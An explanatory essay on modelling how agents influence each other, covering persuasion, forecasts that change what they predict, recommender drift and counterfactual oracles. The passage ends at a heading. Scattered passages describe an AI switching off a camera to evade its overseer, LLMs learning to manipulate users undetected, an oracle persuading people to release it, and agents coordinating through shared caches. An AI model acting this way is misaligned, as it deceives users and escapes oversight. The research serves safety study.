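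The modeller adds a "rationality relation" for each decision, which lists the rules an agent might pick in given circumstances, because the arrows don't determine that choice. It may list several, because an agent can find them equally good. If each agent has one decision and always picks a best response to the others, the outcomes that satisfy all the relations are the Nash equilibria. But a relation can also describe an agent who acts at random or settles for anything close to the best. We could make the user a mechanism again by giving him a relation that returns the same rule whatever the recommender does.

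### Changes that agents do or don't see coming

If an engineer makes the recommender show only polarising posts, the result depends on whether the user finds out before deciding how to read them.

If he doesn't find out, he still trusts a third of posts, and the click rate stays at 0.5. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention, because the agents have already chosen their policies and keep them. If he does find out, he discounts everything, and the click rate falls to 0.4. This is a pre-policy intervention. In the model, a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable, such as the post on the screen, and a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, such as the rule for choosing posts. The terms refer to what the agents know when they choose their policies, not to the order in which they move.

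In this example the difference is only 0.1, but it can be as large as the difference between convicting every defendant and convicting none.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so she is willing to convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

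The prosecutor influences the judge by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He must report the outcome truthfully, and the judge knows what he chose. If the investigation reveals nothing, she acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If it reveals everything, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and gives it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 70 × 3/7 = 30 innocent ones get the result "guilty", so a defendant with that result is guilty with probability 0.5. This makes the judge indifferent between the two verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows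 that 70 are innocent.

No investigation could produce more convictions. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so on average at least half of those she convicts must be guilty. As there are only 30 guilty defendants, she can't convict more than 60 people. To reach this limit, the prosecutor must ensure that every guilty defendant is convicted and that the evidence against those convicted is only just strong enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove similar results for persuasion in general.

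The judge reasons correctly. Her beliefs average out to the true rate of guilt, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. But the investigation doesn't help her. She reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases, by convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without listening.

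Now suppose a corrupt clerk replaces every report with one that reads "guilty". If the judge doesn't know, she follows her rule and convicts all 100 defendants. If she learns about the clerk first, she can't infer anything from the reports, so she still thinks the probability of guilt is 0.3 and acquits all 100.

| | Reports of "guilty" | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 60 |
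| Clerk changes every report, judge doesn't know | 100 | 100 |
| Clerk changes every report, judge knows | 100 | 0 |

The effect of one message can be a poor guide to the effect of a policy. While the judge's rule stays fixed, changing a single report from "innocent" to "guilty" turns an acquittal into a conviction. But arranging for more "guilty" reports won't always get the prosecutor more convictions. If the judge can see what he is doing, convictions fall from 60 to 0 once more than 3/7 of innocent defendants are reported as "guilty". The same problem can arise in a trial of how persuasive a chatbot is. If the participants don't know how it chooses its messages, the trial measures a post-policy effect, which may not last once they find out.

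The prosecutor also benefits from being unable to lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that he can't distort or conceal a result once he has it, so he can get 60 convictions from a judge who understands him. If he could lie, he would report "guilty" every time, the judge would expect him to, and she would acquit everyone.

### Four reasons to care about a decision

The prosecutor gets nothing from his choice of investigation except through the judge's verdict. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, looked for all the ways in which a decision can matter to the agent who makes it. They used multi-agent influence diagrams, the older models from which Hammond and colleagues developed causal games, and found four "reasoning patterns". Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, give informal definitions, on which this table is based:

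| Pattern | How the decision helps the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | It affects the agent's utility without going through another agent's decision | A mouse goes right and finds cheese |
| Manipulation | It affects another agent's utility, so that she does what the agent wants | A shop offers its assistant a commission, and he moves its posts to a better hour |
| Signalling | It tells another agent something that the agent knows and she cares about | A hard-working applicant takes a degree to show an employer that she works hard |
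| Revealing-denying | It controls whether another agent finds something out | A prosecutor orders a blood test whose result the judge will see |

Manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying all work only through another agent's decision. A decision can involve several patterns at once. For example, getting a degree can serve as a signal and also benefit the graduate directly if she enjoys studying.

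"Manipulation" here is a technical term that covers paying an honest wage but not telling a lie. Jones's lie to Smith is closer to signalling, because Jones knows something that matters to Smith, that Clifford isn't planning to murder him, and chooses his words accordingly.

Unlike signalling, revealing-denying doesn't require the agent to know the information. The prosecutor can order a blood test without knowing how it will turn out. An AI system could switch off a camera to stop its overseer from checking on it, without knowing what the camera would have recorded.

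Each pattern corresponds to particular paths in the diagram. Pfeffer and Gal prove that if an agent cares which action it takes, at least one of the patterns must be present. Conversely, if a pattern is present, the agent cares under at least some assignment of numbers to the diagram. As with control incentives, the diagram can rule out a reason to act through someone else but can't establish one.

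The proof assumes that agents ignore information that is irrelevant to them. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example in which this assumption excludes a real form of influence. In a version with two of the three original players, an adviser sees a card, which is equally likely to be high, middle or low, and names one of these to a guesser. The guesser wins $30 if she guesses the card correctly. The adviser gets $10 if she guesses high, $5 if she guesses middle and $1 if she guesses low, whatever the card is.

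None of the patterns applies to the adviser's decision. He can affect what the guesser wins only through her guess, and he wants her to make the same guess whatever the card is, so she has no reason to listen to him. If she ignores him and guesses at random, he gets $5.33 on average. A prosecutor who is free to lie is in the same position, because he too wants the same response whatever the truth is.

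But in another equilibrium, the adviser always says "high" and the guesser always follows his advice. She is right a third of the time, just as she would be if she guessed at random, so she does no worse by following him. He now gets $10. Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge that their method, which uses the patterns to simplify games, can lose equilibria like this one.

The lost equilibrium matters because people often have no strong preference between their options. Suppose two cafés are equally good, and one pays a chatbot's operator for every customer it sends. A tourist who goes wherever the chatbot suggests loses nothing, and the chatbot decides where she eats. An analysis that assumes she ignores uninformative advice would miss the chatbot's influence.

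### When only some agents know

In Hammond and colleagues' two kinds of intervention, either every agent knows about a change in advance or none does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to know about a different set of changes. It arranges the changes in stages. Each agent chooses a policy at the stage that matches what it knows, and that policy stays fixed during later changes. Suppose 20 judges share the defendants equally, and 10 of the judges know about the corrupt clerk. Those 10 acquit everyone and the others convict everyone, so half the defendants go to prison.

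Telling only one agent can also make a promised reward backfire. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob can each cooperate with the other or defect:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1 year each | Alice 5 years, Bob 0 |
| Alice defects | Alice 0, Bob 5 years | 2 years each |

Normally both defect, and they serve four years in total. Now someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Alice sees two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. If she picks between them by tossing a coin, while Bob defects as before, their total sentence averages four and a half years. It makes no difference whether the promise was genuine, because Bob never cooperates, so the reward is never due.

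This depends heavily on the coin toss. Even if Alice believes the promise, cooperating never leaves her better off than defecting, and it adds three years to her sentence if Bob defects. A cautious Alice would defect with or without the promise.

Agents can also gain influence by announcing their own policies. In another of Mishra and colleagues' examples, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

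| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is always better for the leader, so the follower expects it and chooses left, which gives the leader 2. But if the leader commits to bottom and the follower knows this, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 3. The best commitment is to choose top with probability 2/3, which gives the leader about 3.67. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, much as the judge is indifferent when she hears "guilty".

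If the leader secretly commits to bottom, the follower still chooses left, and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give this payoff as 2 in their text but 1 in their payoff table.) The commitment helps the leader only if the follower knows about it, because it works by changing what she expects. The shopkeeper influences her assistant in the same way, by being known to pay bonuses.

### More than one equilibrium

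The recommender's game has a single equilibrium, but many games have several. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with a job market based on the economist Michael Spence's signalling model. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and chooses whether to go to university. An automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not her temperament.

A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs her 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. There are three types of equilibrium:

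| | Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graduates | Nobody | All non-graduates; its rule for graduates can be anything | 5 |
| Some graduates | Half of hard workers | All graduates and 4/5 of non-graduates | 4 |
| All graduates | Everybody | All graduates and at most 3/5 of non-graduates | 3.5 |

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. In the equilibria where the firm hires all graduates, she gets the job at an average cost of 1.5, for an average payoff of 3.5. In an equilibrium with no graduates, she gets -1.5 if the firm's rule is to reject them. So the effect of sending her to university depends on how the firm would treat an applicant it never expected to see.

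If the firm knows about the intervention in advance, it learns nothing from her degree. It would still rather hire an average worker than reject one, so she definitely gets the job and ends up with 3.5. Knowing that the intermediary will adapt can therefore make an effect easier to predict, even though it complicates the model.

When there are several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues answer a question with a set of possible values, or ask whether something is true in every equilibrium. This may not be enough for someone who needs to know what will happen. Sometimes we can change the game instead. Mishra and colleagues show that if the firm can't see whether the worker has a degree, its best hiring rule no longer depends on the worker's policy. With the numbers above, the firm hires everyone, and no worker has a reason to go to university.

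Agents who choose at random make it harder to say what would have happened on a particular occasion. Imagine a judge who tosses a coin whenever the evidence is weak, whichever side it favours, and who convicts a defendant after weak evidence of guilt. If the same toss would have decided the case either way, he would still have convicted her had the weak evidence favoured innocence, so the evidence made no difference. If he would have tossed again, there is only a 50% chance that he would have convicted her. Both possibilities predict the same frequency of convictions for each kind of evidence.

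When we know nothing about how an agent randomises, Hammond and colleagues assume that it does so separately in each situation, so their answer would be 50%. Whether the report caused the conviction may therefore depend on an assumption that we can't confirm from the judge's record.

### Imperfect judges and uncertain prosecutors

Real people may not play an equilibrium. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) notes that people departed from equilibrium strategies in experiments, and that there is no principled way to choose between equilibria. Rationality relations can describe people who settle for less than the best option, but the modeller has to specify how much less.

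This makes a large difference in the persuasion example. The prosecutor can remove the judge's indifference by giving innocent defendants the result "guilty" slightly less often, say with probability 0.42. A perfectly rational judge then strictly prefers to convict after a "guilty" result, and she convicts 59.4% of defendants. But she is right in only 70.6% of cases, compared with 70% if she ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone. A judge who doesn't mind losing 0.6 percentage points of accuracy might do that instead. The prediction for a nearly rational judge therefore ranges from almost 60% convictions to none.

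Other people may follow a different principle. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a player who looks only at the worst that could happen after each move. Suppose moving left could bring her 1 or 4, and moving right could bring her 2 or 3. She moves right, which guarantees her at least 2. If her opponent reveals that the outcome worth 1 won't happen, left guarantees her 4, so she moves left. In the paper's own example, such a revelation raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3. Information changes her choice only if it changes which move has the better worst case, and sometimes the opponent has nothing to reveal that would do this. Evidence that made a bad outcome much less likely, without ruling it out, would not affect her choice, though it might well persuade Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

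The persuader may also lack the facts needed to predict the intermediary's response. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants, but not how many are guilty. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the share who are guilty could be anywhere from 20% to almost 70%. It would be 20% if every conviction was borderline and every acquitted defendant was certainly innocent, and almost 70% if every convicted defendant was certainly guilty and every acquittal was borderline.

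A wrong guess can lose the prosecutor every conviction. Suppose he designs his investigation on the assumption that 30% of defendants are guilty, but the true figure, which the judge knows, is 20%. When she hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is only about 0.37, so she acquits everyone. He could reduce this risk by designing the investigation for 20%, so that an innocent defendant gets the result "guilty" with probability 1/4. If 30% are in fact guilty, he then gets 47.5 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60.

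A mistake about the judge's values has the same effect. If she thinks convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and so requires a 0.6 probability of guilt, the investigation that should have produced 60 convictions produces none. Leaving an intermediary only just willing to comply gets a persuader the most compliance if the persuader's model of her is right, but may get none if the model is slightly wrong.

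We can find reasoning patterns without knowing exact utilities or probabilities. Antos and Pfeffer give the example of an intelligence agency that may contain two confederates working against it. Agents collect information, interpret it and pass it to their superiors. A full analysis would compute every equilibrium and compare the predicted behaviour with what the agents did. It is much easier to check which agents' positions allow manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying, and which information each of them might have a reason to falsify. The agency can use the results to decide whom to watch, although they don't show who is guilty.

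Calculating the effects of interventions in a causal game also requires a lot of computation. Mishra and colleagues say that their method is intractable in general, and they demonstrate it only on small teaching examples like the ones above. For a recommender with millions of users who learn about it at different times, a modeller would have to treat many users alike or go back to treating some as mechanisms.

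## Effects that pass through a changed environment

Jones influences Smith by talking to him, and the prosecutor influences the judge through reports he knows she will read. An agent can also influence people without addressing anyone, by changing the conditions in which they act. Closing a road or raising an interest rate does this. Another example, which researchers have studied in particular detail, is a published forecast that changes the behaviour it is meant to predict.

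### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges him a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, D(θ) is what we would get by intervening to set the parameters to θ. They then define two ways in which a model can be good:

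```
Stable:   E_D(θ)[loss of θ]  ≤  E_D(θ)[loss of θ']     for every θ'
Optimal:  E_D(θ)[loss of θ]  ≤  E_D(θ')[loss of θ']    for every θ'
```

A stable model does at least as well as any other on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we test each model on the data its own deployment would produce. A model can therefore be optimal partly because deploying it makes the data easier to predict.

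Suppose a website forecasts the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry in a given week. Drivers who see a high forecast fill their tanks early, so the chance of a shortage is 0.2 plus half the forecast. (The numbers are invented, purely for illustration.) The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected loss is

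```
(p - q)²  +  q(1 - q)
```

Here (p - q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 - q) measures how unpredictable the event is.

If the website starts with a forecast of 0, shortages occur in 20% of weeks. Retraining on those weeks gives a forecast of 0.2, which raises the chance of a shortage to 0.3. Further retraining gives forecasts of 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, settling at 0.4. The chance of a shortage is then also 0.4, so the forecast is correct. The expected loss is 0.24.

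A forecaster that takes its own influence into account instead chooses p = 0. If we substitute 0.2 + p/2 for q, the expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest when p is 0. The chance of a shortage is then 0.2, so the forecast is wrong, but the loss is only 0.20. The error adds 0.04 to the loss, but the calmer drivers make shortages easier to predict, which reduces the loss by 0.08.

This forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on the drivers but no stake in whether the town has petrol. If the chance of a shortage were 0.3 plus half the forecast p, the expected loss would be 0.3 - 0.1p, so the best forecast would be 1. Shortages would then occur in 80% of weeks, compared with 60% under the correct forecast.

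The squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards honest forecasts when forecasts can't affect outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that no strictly proper rule fixes the problem in general. For each such rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is correct but an incorrect one scores better. They simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, and the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. With only two outcomes, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as we like, but the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, this approach doesn't work.

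Retraining avoids the incentive to mislead, because each round takes people's latest behaviour as given. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. But there may be several correct forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct. Retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above, so the risk to savers depends on the initial forecast.

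There may also be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it they occur, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct if the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision.

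Even so, the forecaster may not have a reason to report them honestly. Suppose the probability of many cases is 0.4 if the government imposes distancing and 0.9 if it doesn't, and the government picks whichever option has the lower forecast. Honest forecasts lead to distancing and an expected loss of 0.24. If the forecaster claims that the probability with distancing is 0.95, the government does nothing, and the forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of only 0.09. Nobody finds out that the forecast for distancing was false, because the government never imposes it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in this way in general. One of their remedies is to tie the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's utility.

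### Learners that make their own data easier

Designers may hope that a system trained only to predict, or only to maximise immediate reward, will not exploit its influence on later data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built some of the first tests of whether this holds in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the collision. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and they wanted to know what would lead the learner to act on it.

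In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | -0.5 | -1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues used a game in which defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. They trained the agent to value only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although nobody had changed the reward. A learner that had cooperated earlier was now in a better environment, so it scored well and the procedure copied it.

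A simpler algorithm, Q-learning, failed for a different reason. It estimates how much reward each action brings, and here it had no outer selection step and ignored future rewards. Even so, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its data on cooperating came from rounds after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its data on defecting from rounds after it had defected, when the reward was -0.5. It treated this correlation between move and reward as the effect of the current move.

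Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw, as in Farquhar and colleagues' test of path-specific objectives. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit their influence on users.

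As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next learner in that copy. This "context swapping" worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

These systems were very small, and the prisoner's dilemma agent had only one adjustable parameter. The results show that a change in the training procedure can reveal an incentive, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Later work found similar behaviour without population-based training. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, standard Q-learning learned to shift simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trained a model to predict such shifts before deployment. Penalising them kept simulated users closer to a baseline that the researchers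 considered safe, but this method also requires someone to choose the baseline.

Language models can learn to exploit their influence too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained to get positive feedback from users can develop ways of manipulating particular users that standard evaluations may not detect. The models' measured reward rose as this happened, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

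### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A forecaster cannot improve its score by influencing its readers if it is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base a design called the counterfactual oracle on this idea. As a worst case, they assume that the system is extremely intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to release it from confinement.

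Each time someone asks the oracle a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure". If one occurs, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

```
R = I × S(F, o)
```

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the unread copy affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other.

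The price is accuracy. If the chance of a petrol shortage is 0.2 when there is no forecast, the counterfactual oracle will answer 0.2. But once drivers read this, the chance rises to 0.3:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance once people read it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the latest data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Takes its influence into account | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

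Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if no one read its predictions, but the predictions it published were still wrong. If a company would have made 6, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true.

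The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when its answer is erased. If that happens once in a hundred questions, it learns nothing from the other 99. People can also ask it only questions they could settle without its answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, they have to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased. Nor can they ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

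For some questions, people want the prediction to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. An oracle that describes what would happen if nobody read its warning suits this purpose. The paper also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

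We could also ask a predictor to imagine that its output will have no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers this but points out that any probability could seem valid if the imagined situation contradicts the training data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead has the predictor forecast what would happen if each possible forecast were published. For the petrol stations, its forecast would be a chance of 0.2 plus half of whatever chance the website publishes. The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset, and nobody may reward or select it for the effects of its published forecasts. Separate code then decides what to publish. If several forecasts would come true once published, as in the bank example, the code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If none would,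 it can publish one that comes close to being correct.

This makes it easier to say who brought about the outcome. If the code publishes a 10% chance of a bank run when a forecast of 90% would also have come true, the people who wrote the criteria have probably prevented a run, and they can't claim they were only reporting the facts. But the design is still a theoretical proposal. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor under assumptions about training that they defend mostly by argument. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

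A counterfactual oracle can still do harm when it has no incentive to, because drivers who see an honest answer of 0.2 will go to the pumps.

### Code, documents and posts

A document or a piece of code can influence people for years, whereas a weekly petrol forecast lasts only until the next one. The author often doesn't know who those people will be. Coordination through traces left in a shared environment is called stigmergy, a term that *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) credits to Grassé. Researchers first described it in termites building nests. Ants do something similar when they leave a scent on the way back from food and other ants follow it.

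AI agents that work together leave such traces all the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, comments and task queues as examples. One agent commits code, and another reads and extends it, without either sending the other a message.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), AI agents live in a simulated grid world where they can create objects with text on them. Other agents can read, edit, move or destroy these objects. Some agents made markers that others later used to find their way and gather food. The objects can outlast their makers and may last forever, so an agent can influence others after it has stopped existing.

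Agents may find these channels without anyone pointing them out. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested nine models in groups of four agents that shared a storage space. Two agents each had half of a computation, and the other two had tasks they could do alone. Nobody told the agents that the others existed. The paper reports that agents can still coordinate through such a store, as some did in July 2026 with a package cache that OpenAI's test environments shared.

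An artefact is a mechanism, but its readers may exercise judgement. A program that automatically installs whatever is in a repository passes on a mistake unchanged, while a programmer who reviews the code may catch it. Many readers also use the same artefact over time, and some change it for later readers.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent meant to influence anyone. If an agent writes down a file's location and a later agent uses the note, the first may have written it to help the other, or only to keep track of its own work.

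### More than one step

A causal diagram with one action and one outcome can't represent this kind of history. Perdomo and colleagues' framework has a similar limit, because it assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. In their model, the current distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the current model:

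```
d_t = Tr(d_(t-1); θ_t)
```

This can describe loan applicants whose finances still reflect a bank's old criteria, or groups of people who hear about a new model at different times. In one version, the population moves only part of the way towards its eventual response each round.

Suppose the drivers behave like this, and the chance of a shortage moves halfway each week towards 0.2 plus half the forecast. The forecast and the chance have both settled at 0.4, and the website switches to a forecast of 0:

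| Week after the switch | Chance of a shortage | Loss with a forecast of 0 | Loss if it had stayed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.240 |

By the fifth week after the switch, the forecaster's total loss is lower than if it had stayed at 0.4, though the first two weeks show no gain. A forecaster that minimises each week's loss separately, allowing for its influence on that week only, ends up with a forecast of 0.30 and a chance of 0.35. One that has to keep to a single forecast and minimises its average loss over many weeks chooses a forecast of 0. A one-step diagram would therefore show that the forecaster has an incentive to influence drivers, but would greatly understate how far it would go to influence them.

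Retraining is also less reliable when the environment has a memory. In an example from Brown and colleagues, it converges only if the data's sensitivity to the model is below 0.5, compared with a limit of 1 without memory.

For artefacts, the state of the environment has to include the documents and code themselves. Suppose an AI system writes a guide that contains an insecure setting, and each new edition keeps the setting with probability 0.9. The setting will appear in an average of nine later editions over the guide's whole life, but a one-step diagram shows only the effect on the next edition. If a modeller leaves out the guide, each insecure system will look like the fault of whoever set it up.

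Safety measures that work for each step may fail for the whole sequence. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. They insist that its reward must depend only on the next answer, since otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Similarly, even if messages of up to five bits are safe, two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer may together produce a dangerous one.

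Brown and colleagues' model includes memory, but people in it always respond by the same rule. Real drivers would eventually notice that the website always forecasts 0 even though the pumps run dry in a fifth of weeks, and they might stop reading it. If the chance of a shortage then stayed at 0.2 whatever the website published, the forecaster would do best to publish 0.2.

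## Measuring how much of an effect passes through other agents

A petrol forecast affects shortages only through the drivers who read it. Most actions also have effects that don't depend on anyone's reaction, and we have to separate the two kinds of effect to find out who made the difference. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for this. Its main example is an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician can accept each recommendation or override it with her own.

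Suppose the patient recovers with probability 0.3 on treatment C, 0.2 on treatment E and 0.9 on treatment D. (These numbers are invented.) The clinician accepts C when the AI recommends it, but she distrusts E and gives D instead. Changing the recommendation from C to E therefore raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.9, even though E is the worst of the three treatments. The whole effect of 0.6 comes from the clinician's reaction, but someone who knew only the total might blame the AI for not recommending E.

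When there is only one decision, we can isolate the clinician's part of the effect by switching off a path, as Pearl does. We keep the AI's actual recommendation, C, for any direct effect on the patient's body, and let the clinician respond as if she had seen E. She gives D, and the chance of recovery rises by 0.6. Isolating her part is harder when treatment lasts several days, because the AI and the clinician keep responding to the patient and to each other.

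### Three imagined worlds

Triantafyllou and colleagues model treatment as a series of steps. At each step the agents act on the current state, and the next state depends on that state, their actions and chance. To measure how much of an action's effect passes through certain agents, they compare three worlds:

1. The new action replaces the original one, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
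2. The original action stays, and everyone responds as they naturally would. When we are analysing a particular case, this is what actually happened.
3. The original action stays, but the chosen agents take the later actions they would have taken in world 1. All other agents take their actions from world 2.

The agent-specific effect is the difference between the last two:

```
agent-specific effect  =  P(outcome in world 3)  -  P(outcome in world 2)
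```

In a hypothetical case, the AI recommended C on the first day and the clinician accepted it. By the second day the patient was critical. The AI recommended a drug, but the clinician overrode it and operated, and the patient died. The drug would have saved him even in critical condition. If the AI had recommended E on the first day, he would have been stable on the second, the clinician would have accepted the drug, and he would have lived.

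| | First day | Condition on the second day | Clinician on the second day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | E | Stable | Accepts the drug | Lives |
| World 2 (actual) | C | Critical | Operates | Dies |
| World 3 | C | Critical | Accepts the drug | Lives |

The total effect of recommending E is the difference between worlds 1 and 2, which is a life saved. The clinician-specific effect is the difference between worlds 3 and 2, which is also a life saved. E would have helped this patient by keeping the clinician from operating.

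World 3 could not occur naturally, because this clinician always operates on critical patients. We have to copy her behaviour from a world where the patient was stable.

### Why switching off paths is not enough

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two kinds of clinician to show why their measure needs a third world. The first kind, like the clinician in the table, looks only at the patient's condition and ignores the AI's recommendation. If we extend the one-step method to two days, she sees E on the first day, but the patient's body still responds to C. Since she ignores the recommendation, nothing changes. The patient becomes critical, she operates and he dies, so the method gives an effect of zero. It leaves out her reaction because she reacts to E only through the patient's condition, which we have prevented E from changing.

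Letting E reach the patient and holding only the AI's later recommendations at what they actually were would not fix this, because it fails for the second kind of clinician, who never overrides the AI. If E is a better treatment than C, the patient does better and the method gives a positive effect "through the clinician", although she accepted every recommendation in both worlds. The agent-specific effect is correctly zero, because in world 3 the AI recommends C and the clinician accepts everything, just as in world 2.

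Ordinary path-specific effects can't reproduce this result because they combine only two worlds. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that a generalised version of these effects can express their measure. It switches off two separate sets of arrows, one for the agents whose influence we want to measure and one for the other agents.

### What the data leave open

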